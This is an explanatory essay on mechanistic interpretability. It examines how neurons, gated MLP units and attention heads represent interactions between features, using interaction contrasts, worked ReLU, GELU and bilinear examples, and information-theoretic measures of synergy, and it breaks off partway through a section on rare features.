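# Joint information about several features in neural network components

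## What does it mean for a component to carry joint information?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network works by finding out what its parts respond to. This is easiest when a part responds to a single property of the input, such as French text or the colour red, but the output of a part often depends on several properties at once. Such a part may carry joint information, meaning information about how the properties occur together. The phrase can mean quite different things, though, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for the others.

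### One neuron and a name

To name Michael Jordan's sport, a language model has to use both his first name and his surname, since other Michaels and other Jordans play other sports or none. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied this case in a series of posts on how language models recall facts. In the part of the model they isolated, the input is the sum of two vectors, one for each name.

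For example, a neuron might receive two signals from this sum. Signal A is 1 when the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and signal B is 1 when the last name is Jordan and 0 otherwise. For each name, the neuron outputs a number, its activation n. What can an observer learn about the name from n?

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, these neurons are in multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write such a layer as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ and the constants b₁ form many weighted sums of the incoming vector h, σ applies the nonlinear function to each sum separately, and W₂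 and b₂ turn the resulting activations into the layer's output.

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "the first name is Michael". On the most common account, the network represents it with a feature direction, a fixed list of numbers that is added to a layer's activations whenever the feature is present. "Michael Jordan" then produces the Michael direction plus the Jordan direction. (Barez and colleagues use "feature" for the internal structure itself, and they require that it both predict the property and causally affect what the model does.) This form of the account goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which also cautions that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input and that only the step from features to activations is linear.

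Researchers have two standard tools for getting from activations back to features. A linear probe tests for a property named in advance, such as "the first name is Michael", by comparing a weighted sum of a layer's activations with a threshold. It needs examples with and without the property. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that needs no named property. It learns a large dictionary of directions from the data and rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. Each direction has a unit, called a latent, that is active when the autoencoder uses that direction. For "Michael Jordan", it might use one latent for the first name and one for the surname, or a single latent for the man.

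### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons respond to more than one feature, which makes it harder to find features by looking at single neurons. The Google DeepMind team found a neuron that was consistently more active on the names of baseball players than on those of other athletes. Used as a classifier, it scored 89.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. On Wikipedia text, the same neuron also responded to the word "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated features.

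The leading explanation is superposition. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold more if they overlap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, the cosine of that angle. Suppose the Michael and Jordan features are neighbours. Measuring how far the activations extend along the Michael direction gives 1 for a Michael with some other surname. For a Jordan with some other first name, it gives 0.31 instead of 0. This error, called interference, does little harm as long as few features are active at a time, which is why a network can benefit from superposition.

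Polysemanticity is thus an observation about neurons, while superposition is a hypothesis about directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example of the first without the second. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with no ReLU, and the first neuron outputs A while the second outputs B. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the Michael direction becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the Jordan direction (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. The first neuron then outputs 0.71A − 0.71B and the second 0.71A + 0.71B. Both neurons are now polysemantic, since each responds to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition. The layer has also lost no information. For example, adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives exactly A, whatever B is. For this reason Shi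 and colleagues adopt a definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that does not refer to neurons. It requires that each feature's direction overlap with at least one other, and that a single decoder still recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy.

Papers sometimes conflate polysemanticity with superposition. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports a neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, whose activation was strongest over circles, squares, and patches of pink or red, and presents this as strong evidence of superposition. But features stored in directions rotated relative to the neurons would produce the same observation, even with no more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues more cautiously class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared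 although the features did not outnumber the neurons.

A neuron can be polysemantic, in a layer full of superposition, and still respond to Michael and Jordan together with just the sum of its responses to each. In the rotated layer, each feature adds a fixed amount to each neuron. Interference is also additive, so Jordan adds the same stray 0.31 whether or not the first name is Michael.

### Three claims about one activation

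Back to the neuron that receives A and B. The statement that n carries joint information about them can mean any of the following:

- *Joint dependence.* The activation depends on more than one feature. For some name, a change in the first name alone changes n, and for some name a change in the surname alone does.
- *Interaction.* The dependence is not a sum of per-feature effects. No baseline, Michael effect and Jordan effect add up to the right n for all four combinations.
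- *Added information.* An observer who already has a separate readout of each feature learns something further about the name from n.

Two simple neurons show how far apart the first two are.

| Name | A | B | n = A + B | n = A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both neurons depend on both features. In the first, "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1, and those two numbers account for the whole column. In the second, "Michael" adds 0 when the surname is Duncan and 1 when it is Jordan, so no single number can describe its effect. The interaction contrast measures this difference as n(both) − n(A only) − n(B only) + n(neither). For the sum it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and for the conjunction it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The Google DeepMind team calls the same quantity "non-linear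 excess" and points out that a neuron computing A OR B scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If n depends on at most one of the features, the four terms cancel, so a nonzero contrast implies joint dependence. Joint dependence does not imply a nonzero contrast, because the sum depends on both features and scores 0. A single ReLU neuron can compute the conjunction if its threshold is set so that the two features together exceed it but neither does alone.

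Researchers often label a neuron or a latent by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and looking for what they share. Both neurons in the table are most active on "Michael Jordan", so they could get the same label. They differ only in the middle rows, which a search for top examples will tend to leave out.

Neuroscientists made this distinction before interpretability researchers did. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Rigotti and colleagues with introducing the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode a combination of variables. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* distinguishes linear mixed selectivity, where a neuron's responses to several variables add, from nonlinear mixed selectivity, where the response to a combination differs from the sum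 of the responses to its parts. In an analysis of variance, that difference is an interaction effect.

### What the readouts already contain

Whether a component adds information, by contrast, depends on what the observer already knows. If the separate readouts of A and B are perfect, the observer can work out A AND B from them. The conjunction neuron then adds no information, even though it shows a clear interaction.

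In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) describes a layer with one neuron for every pair of a shape and a colour, such as "red circle" or "blue square", though he uses the example to make a different point. Each neuron detects a conjunction, but a linear probe for "red" still works perfectly because it only has to add up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. Probes for shapes work the same way. Together, the colour and shape probes recover everything in the layer, even though it has no neuron for red and, in Olah's view, no "red" feature either, so a successful probe is weak evidence about how the layer organises its information.

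The answer changes when the readout is imperfect. Shi and colleagues describe a layer that compresses two features into one number, h = A − B. ReLU(h) then serves as the estimate of A, and ReLU(−h) as the estimate of B. We can extend their example with a neuron elsewhere in the network that computes A AND B.

| A | B | h = A − B | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | n = A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
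| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readouts are right in the first three rows and wrong in the last, where both features are present but cancel, so both are estimated as absent. The readouts still score very well by the usual standard, variance explained. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both occur together on one input in 10,000, and each readout accounts for about 99% of the variance in its feature by Shi and colleagues' formula. The neuron supplies the information needed to distinguish inputs with neither feature from inputs with both, which the two estimates alone do not.

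The additive neuron n = A + B separates the first and last rows just as well, giving 0 on the first and 2 on the last. A neuron can therefore add information to a set of readouts without any interaction between the features. It need not even depend on both features, since a neuron that tracks only A will improve on a poor readout of A. Showing that a component beats the per-feature readouts does not by itself show that it does anything with the combination.

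Whether a component adds information beyond the per-feature readouts depends on which readouts are allowed as well as how good they are. If the readout of A can use the conjunction neuron as well as h, then ReLU(h) + n equals A in all four rows, a similar formula gives B, and the neuron no longer adds anything beyond the two readouts. Any claim that a component holds more than the per-feature readouts, including a claim measured in bits, should specify which activations those readouts could use and what form they could take.

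### Explaining a network as a list of features

Much interpretability work aims to list the features and what each one does. Such a list fully explains a component only if the features' effects add. For an additive neuron with 20 features, each present or absent, a baseline and 20 effects predict its output on all 1,048,576 combinations. If the features interact, the prediction may need another 190 numbers for the pairs, more for the triples, and in the worst case a separate number for every combination. Olah argues more generally that when independent features compose, the number of things to understand grows in proportion to the number of features, and that otherwise it can grow exponentially.

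An additive account fails for the athletes. Suppose each first name and each surname has its own basketball score, and a player's score is the sum of the two. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so both should score above the cut-off for "plays basketball". But their scores add up to the same total as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the same four parts go into each total. So if both real players clear the cut-off, at least one of the recombined names does too, whatever the scores and cut-off are. A model that accepts both real players and rejects both recombined names must therefore contain an interaction between first name and surname, though this doesn't establish whether the interaction is in one neuron or spread over many.

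An interaction is always relative to a chosen set of features, so adding features to the list can remove it. If "is Michael Jordan" is a feature in its own right, the conjunction neuron has a single cause with a single effect, and the description no longer includes an interaction. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". I don't think this makes the distinction meaningless, because listing combinations can make the list much longer. A thousand first names and a thousand surnames take 2,000 entries, while their pairs take a million. A network that knows facts about only a few thousand people would need only a few thousand of those pairs, but nobody can tell which ones from a list of the names.

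## How can one neuron detect that two features occur together?

A network that can recall facts about particular pairs of names has to respond to the pairs themselves at some point, and a single neuron is the smallest part that can do this. Whether it does depends on how the neuron transforms its weighted sum of inputs. If it passes the sum on unchanged, each name adds the same amount to the output whether or not the other is present, so the neuron never responds to the pair itself. A neuron that applies a threshold to the sum, or multiplies two sums, usually does.

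### The contrast as a difference of differences

Suppose the first name changes from Tim to Michael. If the surname is Duncan, the activation changes by n(A only) − n(neither). If the surname is Jordan, it changes by n(both) − n(B only). The effects of the two names add exactly when these changes are equal, and subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction contrast:

n(both) − n(A only) − n(B only) + n(neither)

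Starting from a change of surname gives the same expression, so the contrast doesn't depend on which feature comes first. It also completes the description of the neuron. For features with values 0 or 1, every possible pattern of activations has the form

n = n(neither) + αA + βB + γAB

where α is the effect of A alone, β is the effect of B alone and γ is the contrast. If γ is zero, the dependence is additive with nothing left over.

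Google DeepMind derives the formula slightly differently. A neuron's average activation is often far from zero, so the team subtracts the "neither" activation from the other three, then compares the effect of the full name with the sum of the separate effects of the first and last names. In real data, many names contain Michael without Jordan, so each of the four terms is an average over names.

Now take a linear neuron, which outputs its weighted sum unchanged. If the input is the Michael direction times A plus the Jordan direction times B, the neuron outputs w_A A + w_B B + b. Here w_A is the dot product of the neuron's input weights with the Michael direction, w_B is the same for Jordan, and b is a constant called the bias. The contrast is

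(w_A + w_B + b) − (w_A + b) − (w_B + b) + b = 0

for any weights and any bias. Overlap between the two directions changes w_A and w_B, but it can't make the contrast nonzero. Nor can adding up several linear neurons, because the total has the same form.

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) proves a related result for whole feedforward networks. If two input features interact in the output, both must feed into at least one common hidden unit through nonzero weights, because features combined only in the final weighted sum cannot interact.

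The zero contrast for linear neurons assumes that the input is a sum of per-feature directions. If an earlier layer has computed the conjunction and added a direction for it, a linear neuron that reads this direction will have a nonzero contrast. The Google DeepMind team therefore compares the total contrast at a neuron's output with the part that the neuron's own nonlinear function creates.

### One threshold, four inputs

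The first four rows below show ReLU(A + B + b) as the bias b falls from 0 to −1.5, and the last three use other weights.

| Neuron | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(A + B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(A + B − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(A + B − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(A + B − 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(A − B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
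| ReLU(1 − A − B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(3A + B − 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The neuron in the first row is nonlinear, but its sum is never negative on these inputs, so the ReLU has no effect and the contrast is 0. With a bias of −0.5, "Jordan" adds 0.5 to the activation for a Tim and 1 for a Michael. With a bias of −1, either name alone only brings the sum to zero, and the neuron computes A AND B exactly. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats this neuron as the naive way to compute conjunctions, with one neuron for each pair of features. Lowering the bias further weakens the response to the pair without making it more selective, and at −2 the neuron outputs 0 on all four inputs.

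The contrast alone doesn't identify a conjunction detector. The neurons with biases −0.5 and −1.5 both score 0.5, although only the first is active for A alone. ReLU(3A + B − 2) scores 1 and is also active for A alone. ReLU(1 − A − B) also scores 1, but is active only when both features are absent. Telling these neurons apart requires the activations for all four combinations of A and B.

For general weights, ReLU(w_A A + w_B B + b) is a strict conjunction detector if three conditions hold:

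- A alone does not activate it: w_A + b ≤ 0.
- B alone does not activate it: w_B + b ≤ 0.
- Both together do: w_A + w_B + b > 0.

The first and third conditions force w_B to be positive, and the second and third do the same for w_A. The bias must be negative, with a magnitude at least as large as the larger weight, so the response to the pair can be at most as large as the smaller weight. For example, ReLU(3A + B − 3) is a strict detector, but it reaches only 1 when both features are present, which is no more than a strict detector can reach with a weight of 1 on A. Tsang and colleagues, who estimate the strength of interactions from weights alone, reject the arithmetic mean of the weights as a measure for similar reasons, since it can be large when one of the weights is zero and there is no interaction.

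The size of a contrast also depends on the neuron's scale. Doubling both weights and the bias doubles the contrast without changing which inputs activate the neuron, so contrasts from different neurons need rescaling before they can be compared.

ReLU(A − B) detects A without B. Its contrast is negative because "Michael" adds 1 to the output when the surname is Duncan but nothing when it is Jordan. If we define B′ = 1 − B, so that B′ is 1 when the surname is not Jordan, the same neuron becomes ReLU(A + B′ − 1). It therefore detects the conjunction of "Michael" and "not Jordan", and the sign of the contrast depends on which value of the feature we call 1. The compressed layer of Shi and colleagues also used this neuron to estimate A, which is why the estimate failed when both features were present.

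A single ReLU neuron cannot compute every combination of two features. The slope of ReLU never decreases, so the contrast is at least zero when the two weights have the same sign and at most zero when they have opposite signs. A OR B has a contrast of −1, so it would need weights of opposite signs, but then the feature with the negative weight could never activate the neuron alone. A later layer can still compute A OR B as A + B − ReLU(A + B − 1), and it can compute "exactly one of the two" by subtracting the ReLU term twice. Every function of two 0/1 features is a constant plus multiples of A, B and AB, so a later layer can compute any of them from the two features and one conjunction neuron.

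Every other active feature with a nonzero weight also shifts the neuron's sum. Hänni and colleagues call these contributions interference terms. Suppose a third feature C enters the conjunction detector with weight 1. When C is present, ReLU(A + B + C − 1) becomes ReLU(A + B), and the contrast between A and B falls from 1 to 0. In ReLU(A + B + C − 2), which detects all three features together, the contrast between A and B is instead 0 without C and 1 with it. A contrast measured in one context may therefore not hold in another, which becomes a serious problem once many conjunctions share a few neurons.

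### Smooth thresholds

Many language models use GELU instead of ReLU in their MLP layers. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines GELU(x) as xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. GELU(x) is almost x for large positive x and almost 0 for large negative x. In between, the curve bends gradually and dips slightly below zero for negative x.

For GELU(A + B − 1), the weighted sum is −1 with neither feature, 0 with either one alone and 1 with both. The corresponding activations are −0.16, 0 and 0.84. Because the single-feature activations are zero, the contrast is GELU(1) + GELU(−1). *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives the identity GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function, so the contrast is about 0.68. For the corresponding ReLU neuron, it is 1. GELU also produces an interaction over a wider range of biases than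 ReLU does.

| Bias b | Contrast of ReLU(A + B + b) | Contrast of GELU(A + B + b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.27 |

A GELU neuron thus gives a weaker conjunction than a ReLU neuron at the best bias, but some interaction at biases where ReLU gives none. Larger weights reduce the difference. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) notes that the two functions nearly match except within a few units of zero. With weights of 3 and a bias of −3, the GELU neuron has a contrast of 2.99, against 3 for ReLU.

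Because the activation function dips below zero, a neuron can also detect that both features are present while looking inactive. With a bias of −2, the activation is about −0.05 for neither feature, −0.16 for either feature alone and 0 for both, so anyone who treats zero as "off" would miss the detection. Google DeepMind raises the possibility that a model implements an AND in this way, using negative activations to distinguish the other cases.

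### Multiplying two sums

In most recent language models, each neuron in an MLP layer instead computes two weighted sums of the input, applies a nonlinear function to one of them, called the gate, and multiplies the result by the other sum. Shazeer (2020) tested several variants of this design in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, including GEGLU, which applies GELU to the gate, and SwiGLU, which applies Swish, a similar curve given by Swish(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)). According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU remains the most widely adopted gated variant, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

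The effect of the multiplication is clearest without the nonlinear function, in what Shazeer calls the bilinear variant. Suppose features A and B enter the gate with weights g_A and g_B, and the other sum with weights u_A and u_B. The neuron then outputs

(g_A A + g_B B)(u_A A + u_B B) = g_A u_A A² + g_B u_B B² + (g_A u_B + g_B u_A)AB

The first two terms each involve one feature. The last is the cross term. For 0/1 features, its coefficient, g_A u_B + g_B u_A, equals the interaction contrast.

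If the gate responds only to A and the other sum only to B, each with weight 1, the output is AB, so the neuron is a strict conjunction detector and needs no bias. But multiplication doesn't guarantee an interaction. For example, (A + B)(A − B) equals A² − B² because the cross terms cancel. If both sums are A − B, the neuron outputs (A − B)², which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and has a contrast of −2. A single ReLU neuron cannot compute this function.

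Bilinear neurons also differ from ReLU neurons in that the contrast between A and B doesn't depend on which other features are active. A third feature or a bias in either sum adds terms to the product but doesn't change the coefficient of AB.

SwiGLU loses some of this simplicity. Writing S for Swish, and leaving out biases and other features, its contrast is

u_A[S(g_A + g_B) − S(g_A)] + u_B[S(g_A + g_B) − S(g_B)]

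Each bracket is the amount by which one feature changes the gate when the other is already present. When the gate weights are large and positive, Swish is close to the identity and the expression approaches g_A u_B + g_B u_A. With smaller weights the interaction is weaker. For example, the neuron Swish(A)·B outputs 0.73 instead of 1 when both features are present. Other active features can now also change the contrast, because they move the gate to a different point on the Swish curve.

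A neuron that multiplies two sums may be using both to detect the same feature. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) studies twelve models and finds that the two weight vectors of most neurons are close to perpendicular. Yet it describes neurons whose two vectors both seem to test for the same concept, such as the word "well" as the next token, and calls this double checking. Perpendicular vectors can do this because both can partly align with the same direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that uses both directions is positive in only a quarter of the plane, instead of the half-plane it would cover if both sums used (1, 0). The interaction between the two directions may therefore help the neuron detect one feature more precisely.

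Another complication is that a gated neuron can have a positive activation when both of its sums are negative, as Gerstner and Schütze point out. This happens because Swish is slightly negative for inputs a little below zero, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. With a gate sum of −1 and a second sum of −3, the activation is 0.81, which is more than the 0.73 produced when both sums are 1.

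### Features at two positions in a text

Attention heads also multiply weighted sums, but the two factors come from different positions in the text. A head computes a score that determines how much position q, the query, draws on position k, the key. It multiplies the activations at the two positions, x_q and x_k, by separate matrices and takes the dot product of the results. If W combines the two matrices, the score is x_qᵀWx_k.

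Let x_q contain feature A with direction a, and x_k contain feature B with direction d, alongside remainders r_q and r_k. Multiplying out gives

AB(aᵀWd) + A(aᵀWr_k) + B(r_qᵀWd) + r_qᵀWr_k

The contrast equals aᵀWd, which depends only on the head's weights and the two directions. The other terms involve at most one of the two features.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. It uses sparse autoencoders to write the activations at each position as a sum of features, a bias and an error. The score is then the sum of terms for pairs of features and terms that involve the bias or the error.

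In one prompt, Kamath and colleagues ask whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and the model answers yes. Some attention heads had higher scores when a "yellow" feature at the query position met a "banana" feature at the key position, and lower scores when "red" met "banana". Other heads showed the opposite pattern. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. To test the role of the feature pairs, they weakened "yellow" and added "red" on the query side of these heads. The attention patterns shifted as predicted, and the answer changed from yes to no. This is stronger evidence than the expansion alone, because any attention score can be split into feature pairs, whether or not the model uses the chosen features.

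A head can also combine several interactions. For a prompt in which "Aunt Mary" should continue with "Sue", part of the score came from pairing "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", and another part came from features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. Pairings across these two groups contributed little. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of structure by dividing the space of queries and keys into low-dimensional parts. The score is high when a query feature and a key feature align within one of these parts.

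A function called softmax converts the scores for all key positions into attention weights that sum to 1, so raising one position's score lowers the weights of the others. A term that depends only on the query adds the same amount to every score and therefore doesn't change the weights. This means a query feature can change where the head attends only by interacting with something that differs between the keys. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition between positions, and that explaining why a head attends to one position may require knowing why it doesn't attend to others. Rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode word order, complicate the analysis further by making W depend on the positions.

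### Reading interactions from the weights

Since the contrast of a bilinear neuron depends only on its weights and the feature directions, it should be possible to find interactions without running the model on any data. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) do this for whole layers in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. For a neuron with weight vectors w and v, they form a matrix whose entry for inputs i and j is ½(w_i v_j + w_j v_i). Each pair appears twice, once in each order, so the contrast is twice this entry. They then add up the matrices of all neurons, weighted by each neuron's effect on a chosen output direction, to get a single matrix Q. The layer's output in that direction is exactly xᵀQx, even if no individual neuron computes the conjunction.

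To simplify Q, Pearce and colleagues split it into eigenvectors, perpendicular directions whose contributions to the output add without cross terms. Each contributes its eigenvalue times the square of the input's extent along it. For a pure conjunction this amounts to the identity

AB = ¼(A + B)² − ¼(A − B)²

When only A is present, the two squares contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel. When both features are present, the first square contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. The interaction between A and B is now expressed as a difference between two separate terms, which is an example of how an interaction depends on the choice of features.

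Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple short stories. One output feature turns a boost for negative words into a boost for positive words if the current token is a negation such as "not". Its matrix has large entries for pairs of a sentiment feature and a negation feature, and negligible entries for pairs of the same kind, so it resembles an AND. The matrix has two prominent eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. These two eigenvectors account for only part of the behaviour. Their combined output has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. The researchers also say that they cherry-picked the example.

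This method needs a layer without a nonlinear gate, and removing the gate seems to reduce performance only slightly. In Shazeer's comparison of models with equal parameters and computation, the final log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for bilinear layers and 1.636 for SwiGLU. However, the most widely used models still have the gate, so an interaction matrix can only approximate what their layers do. Even in a bilinear model, researchers need to know which directions to examine. Pearce and colleagues take these from sparse autoencoders in their language models, so the feature directions depend on data, although the interactions between them do not.

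### When a strong feature looks like two

So far features have been either present or absent, but in a network they can also vary in strength. The simplest detector, ReLU(A + B − 1), then fails because it outputs 1 both when A and B each have strength 1 and when A has strength 2 and B is absent. Hänni and colleagues limit their claim that this neuron equals A AND B to inputs of 0 or 1.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A ReLU neuron's output depends on its input only through one weighted sum, and a strong enough A can raise that sum to any level that A and B reach together. If feature strengths had a known upper limit, setting the bias below the negative of that limit would prevent either feature from activating the neuron alone. But the neuron would also miss pairs in which both features are weak.

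An ideal product neuron avoids this mistake because AB is zero whenever B is absent, however strong A is. Different pairs of strengths can still give the same output, which is 1 both when the two features have strength 1 and when they have strengths 2 and 0.5. Avoiding the mistake also requires each sum to respond to only one feature. If the feature directions overlap by 0.31, as in the pentagon, the neuron computes (A + 0.31B)(0.31A + B), which is 1.72 when both features have strength 1. When only A is present, the output is 0.31A², which is 0.31 at strength 1 but exceeds 1.72 at strength 2.4, where it is 1.79.

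A second neuron can remove the ambiguity. ReLU(A − B) is 0 when both features have strength 1, and 2 when A has strength 2 and B is absent. The conjunction detector has the same activation in both cases, but the two neurons' activations together distinguish them. An observer who sees only the detector has to judge which case is more likely from how common each one is. If the first case occurs once in 10,000 inputs and the second once in 1,000, and no other inputs produce an activation of 1, then ten out of every eleven such activations come from A alone.

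## How many bits of joint information does a neuron carry?

Information theory measures, in bits, how well an observer can infer the features from a neuron's activation alone. This depends on how common each combination of features is. The interaction contrast compares the sizes of activations and ignores how often each one occurs, whereas a measure in bits depends on these frequencies and only on whether activations are the same or different, not on their sizes.

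### Three neurons in bits

The entropy of a variable X is the observer's average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the values X can take, and p(x) is the probability of each. A feature present on half of inputs has an entropy of 1 bit. One present on 1% of inputs has only 0.08 bits, because an observer who always guesses "absent" is rarely wrong.

The mutual information between n and A is the amount by which the entropy of n falls when the observer learns A:

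I(n;A) = H(n) − H(n|A)

Here H(n|A) is the entropy of n that remains on average. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(n;A) is also the number of bits that n carries about A. Similarly, I(n;A,B) is the number of bits that n carries about the two features together. Net synergy compares this total with the two separate amounts:

net synergy = I(n;A,B) − I(n;A) − I(n;B)

Suppose that A and B are independent and each is present half the time. The neuron n = A AND B is then active on a quarter of inputs, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Since A and B together determine n, all of this is information about the pair. Once A is known, the remaining uncertainty about n is 0 bits if A is absent and 1 bit if A is present, since n then equals B. The average is 0.5 bits, so the neuron carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about A, and by symmetry the same about B. Its net synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189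 bits.

The additive neuron A + B outputs 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its output has 1.5 bits of entropy. Once A is known, two equally likely outputs remain, which leaves 1 bit, so the neuron carries 0.5 bits about each feature. The last neuron in the table, A XOR B, is active when exactly one feature is present. It is active half the time whether or not A is present, and the same is true for B, so it carries no information about either feature alone.

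| Neuron | Contrast | Bits about the pair | Bits about A | Bits about B | Net synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| A XOR B | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The purely additive neuron has more than twice the net synergy of the conjunction detector. Positive net synergy therefore doesn't establish an interaction.

Positive net synergy shows that a neuron n depends jointly on features A and B, at least if no unlisted feature affects the neuron. If n depended only on A, learning B as well would add no information about n, so I(n;A,B) would equal I(n;A) and the net synergy would be −I(n;B), which is never positive.

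### Where the additive neuron's synergy comes from

Mutual information obeys a chain rule: the bits about a pair are the bits about one member plus the bits about the other once the first is known. So I(n;A,B) = I(n;A) + I(n;B|A), and net synergy equals I(n;B|A) − I(n;B). The same rule splits the information that B shares with A and n together in two ways:

I(A;B) + I(n;B|A) = I(n;B) + I(A;B|n)

Rearranging gives

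net synergy = I(A;B|n) − I(A;B)

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) uses this identity with the opposite sign and calls it co-information. The identity describes net synergy without comparing the neuron's activation to any sum of effects. If the features are independent, the last term is zero, and net synergy is the amount of information A and B give about each other once n is known. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) interprets synergy similarly, as the coupling that remains between independent sources when the target is known.

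For A + B, an output of n = 1 means that exactly one of the two names matches, so learning whether the first name is Michael reveals whether the surname is Jordan. This provides 1 bit of information on half of all inputs. The outputs 0 and 2 already determine both features, so the average is 0.5 bits. For A AND B, an output of 0 leaves three possible combinations. Learning "Michael" then rules out "Jordan", while learning "not Michael" leaves "Jordan" and "not Jordan" equally likely. A and B share an average of 0.25 bits when the output is 0, which happens on three quarters of inputs, so the average over all inputs is 0.189 bits.

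A + B has synergy because "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" produce the same activation. Doubling one weight removes this ambiguity, since A + 2B outputs a different number (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each combination. The neuron then carries 2 bits about the pair and 1 bit about each feature, so its net synergy is 0, even though it is as additive as A + B.

An interaction can also occur without net synergy. ReLU(A + 2B − 0.5) outputs 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 for the four combinations of A and B. Its contrast is 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.5, but the four outputs are again all different, so its net synergy is 0.

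No other measure built from mutual information would do better on these examples. Relabelling a neuron's outputs leaves every mutual information unchanged as long as different outputs stay different, but it can change whether the neuron is additive. For instance, ReLU(A + B − 0.5) outputs 0, 0.5 and 1.5 where A + B outputs 0, 1 and 2. The two carry identical information, but only A + B is additive. The review *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) calls this insensitivity to labels equivalence-class invariance. It points out that this invariance separates the study of statistics from the study of mechanisms, because different mechanisms can produce distributions that differ only in their labels.

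### Rare, correlated and measured features

Features in language models are usually present on far fewer than half of inputs. If A and B are independent and each is present on 1% of inputs, A AND B carries about 0.0015 bits about the pair and 0.0007 bits about each feature. Its net synergy is about 0.00014 bits. The net synergy of A + B is 0.0198 bits, about 140 times as much.

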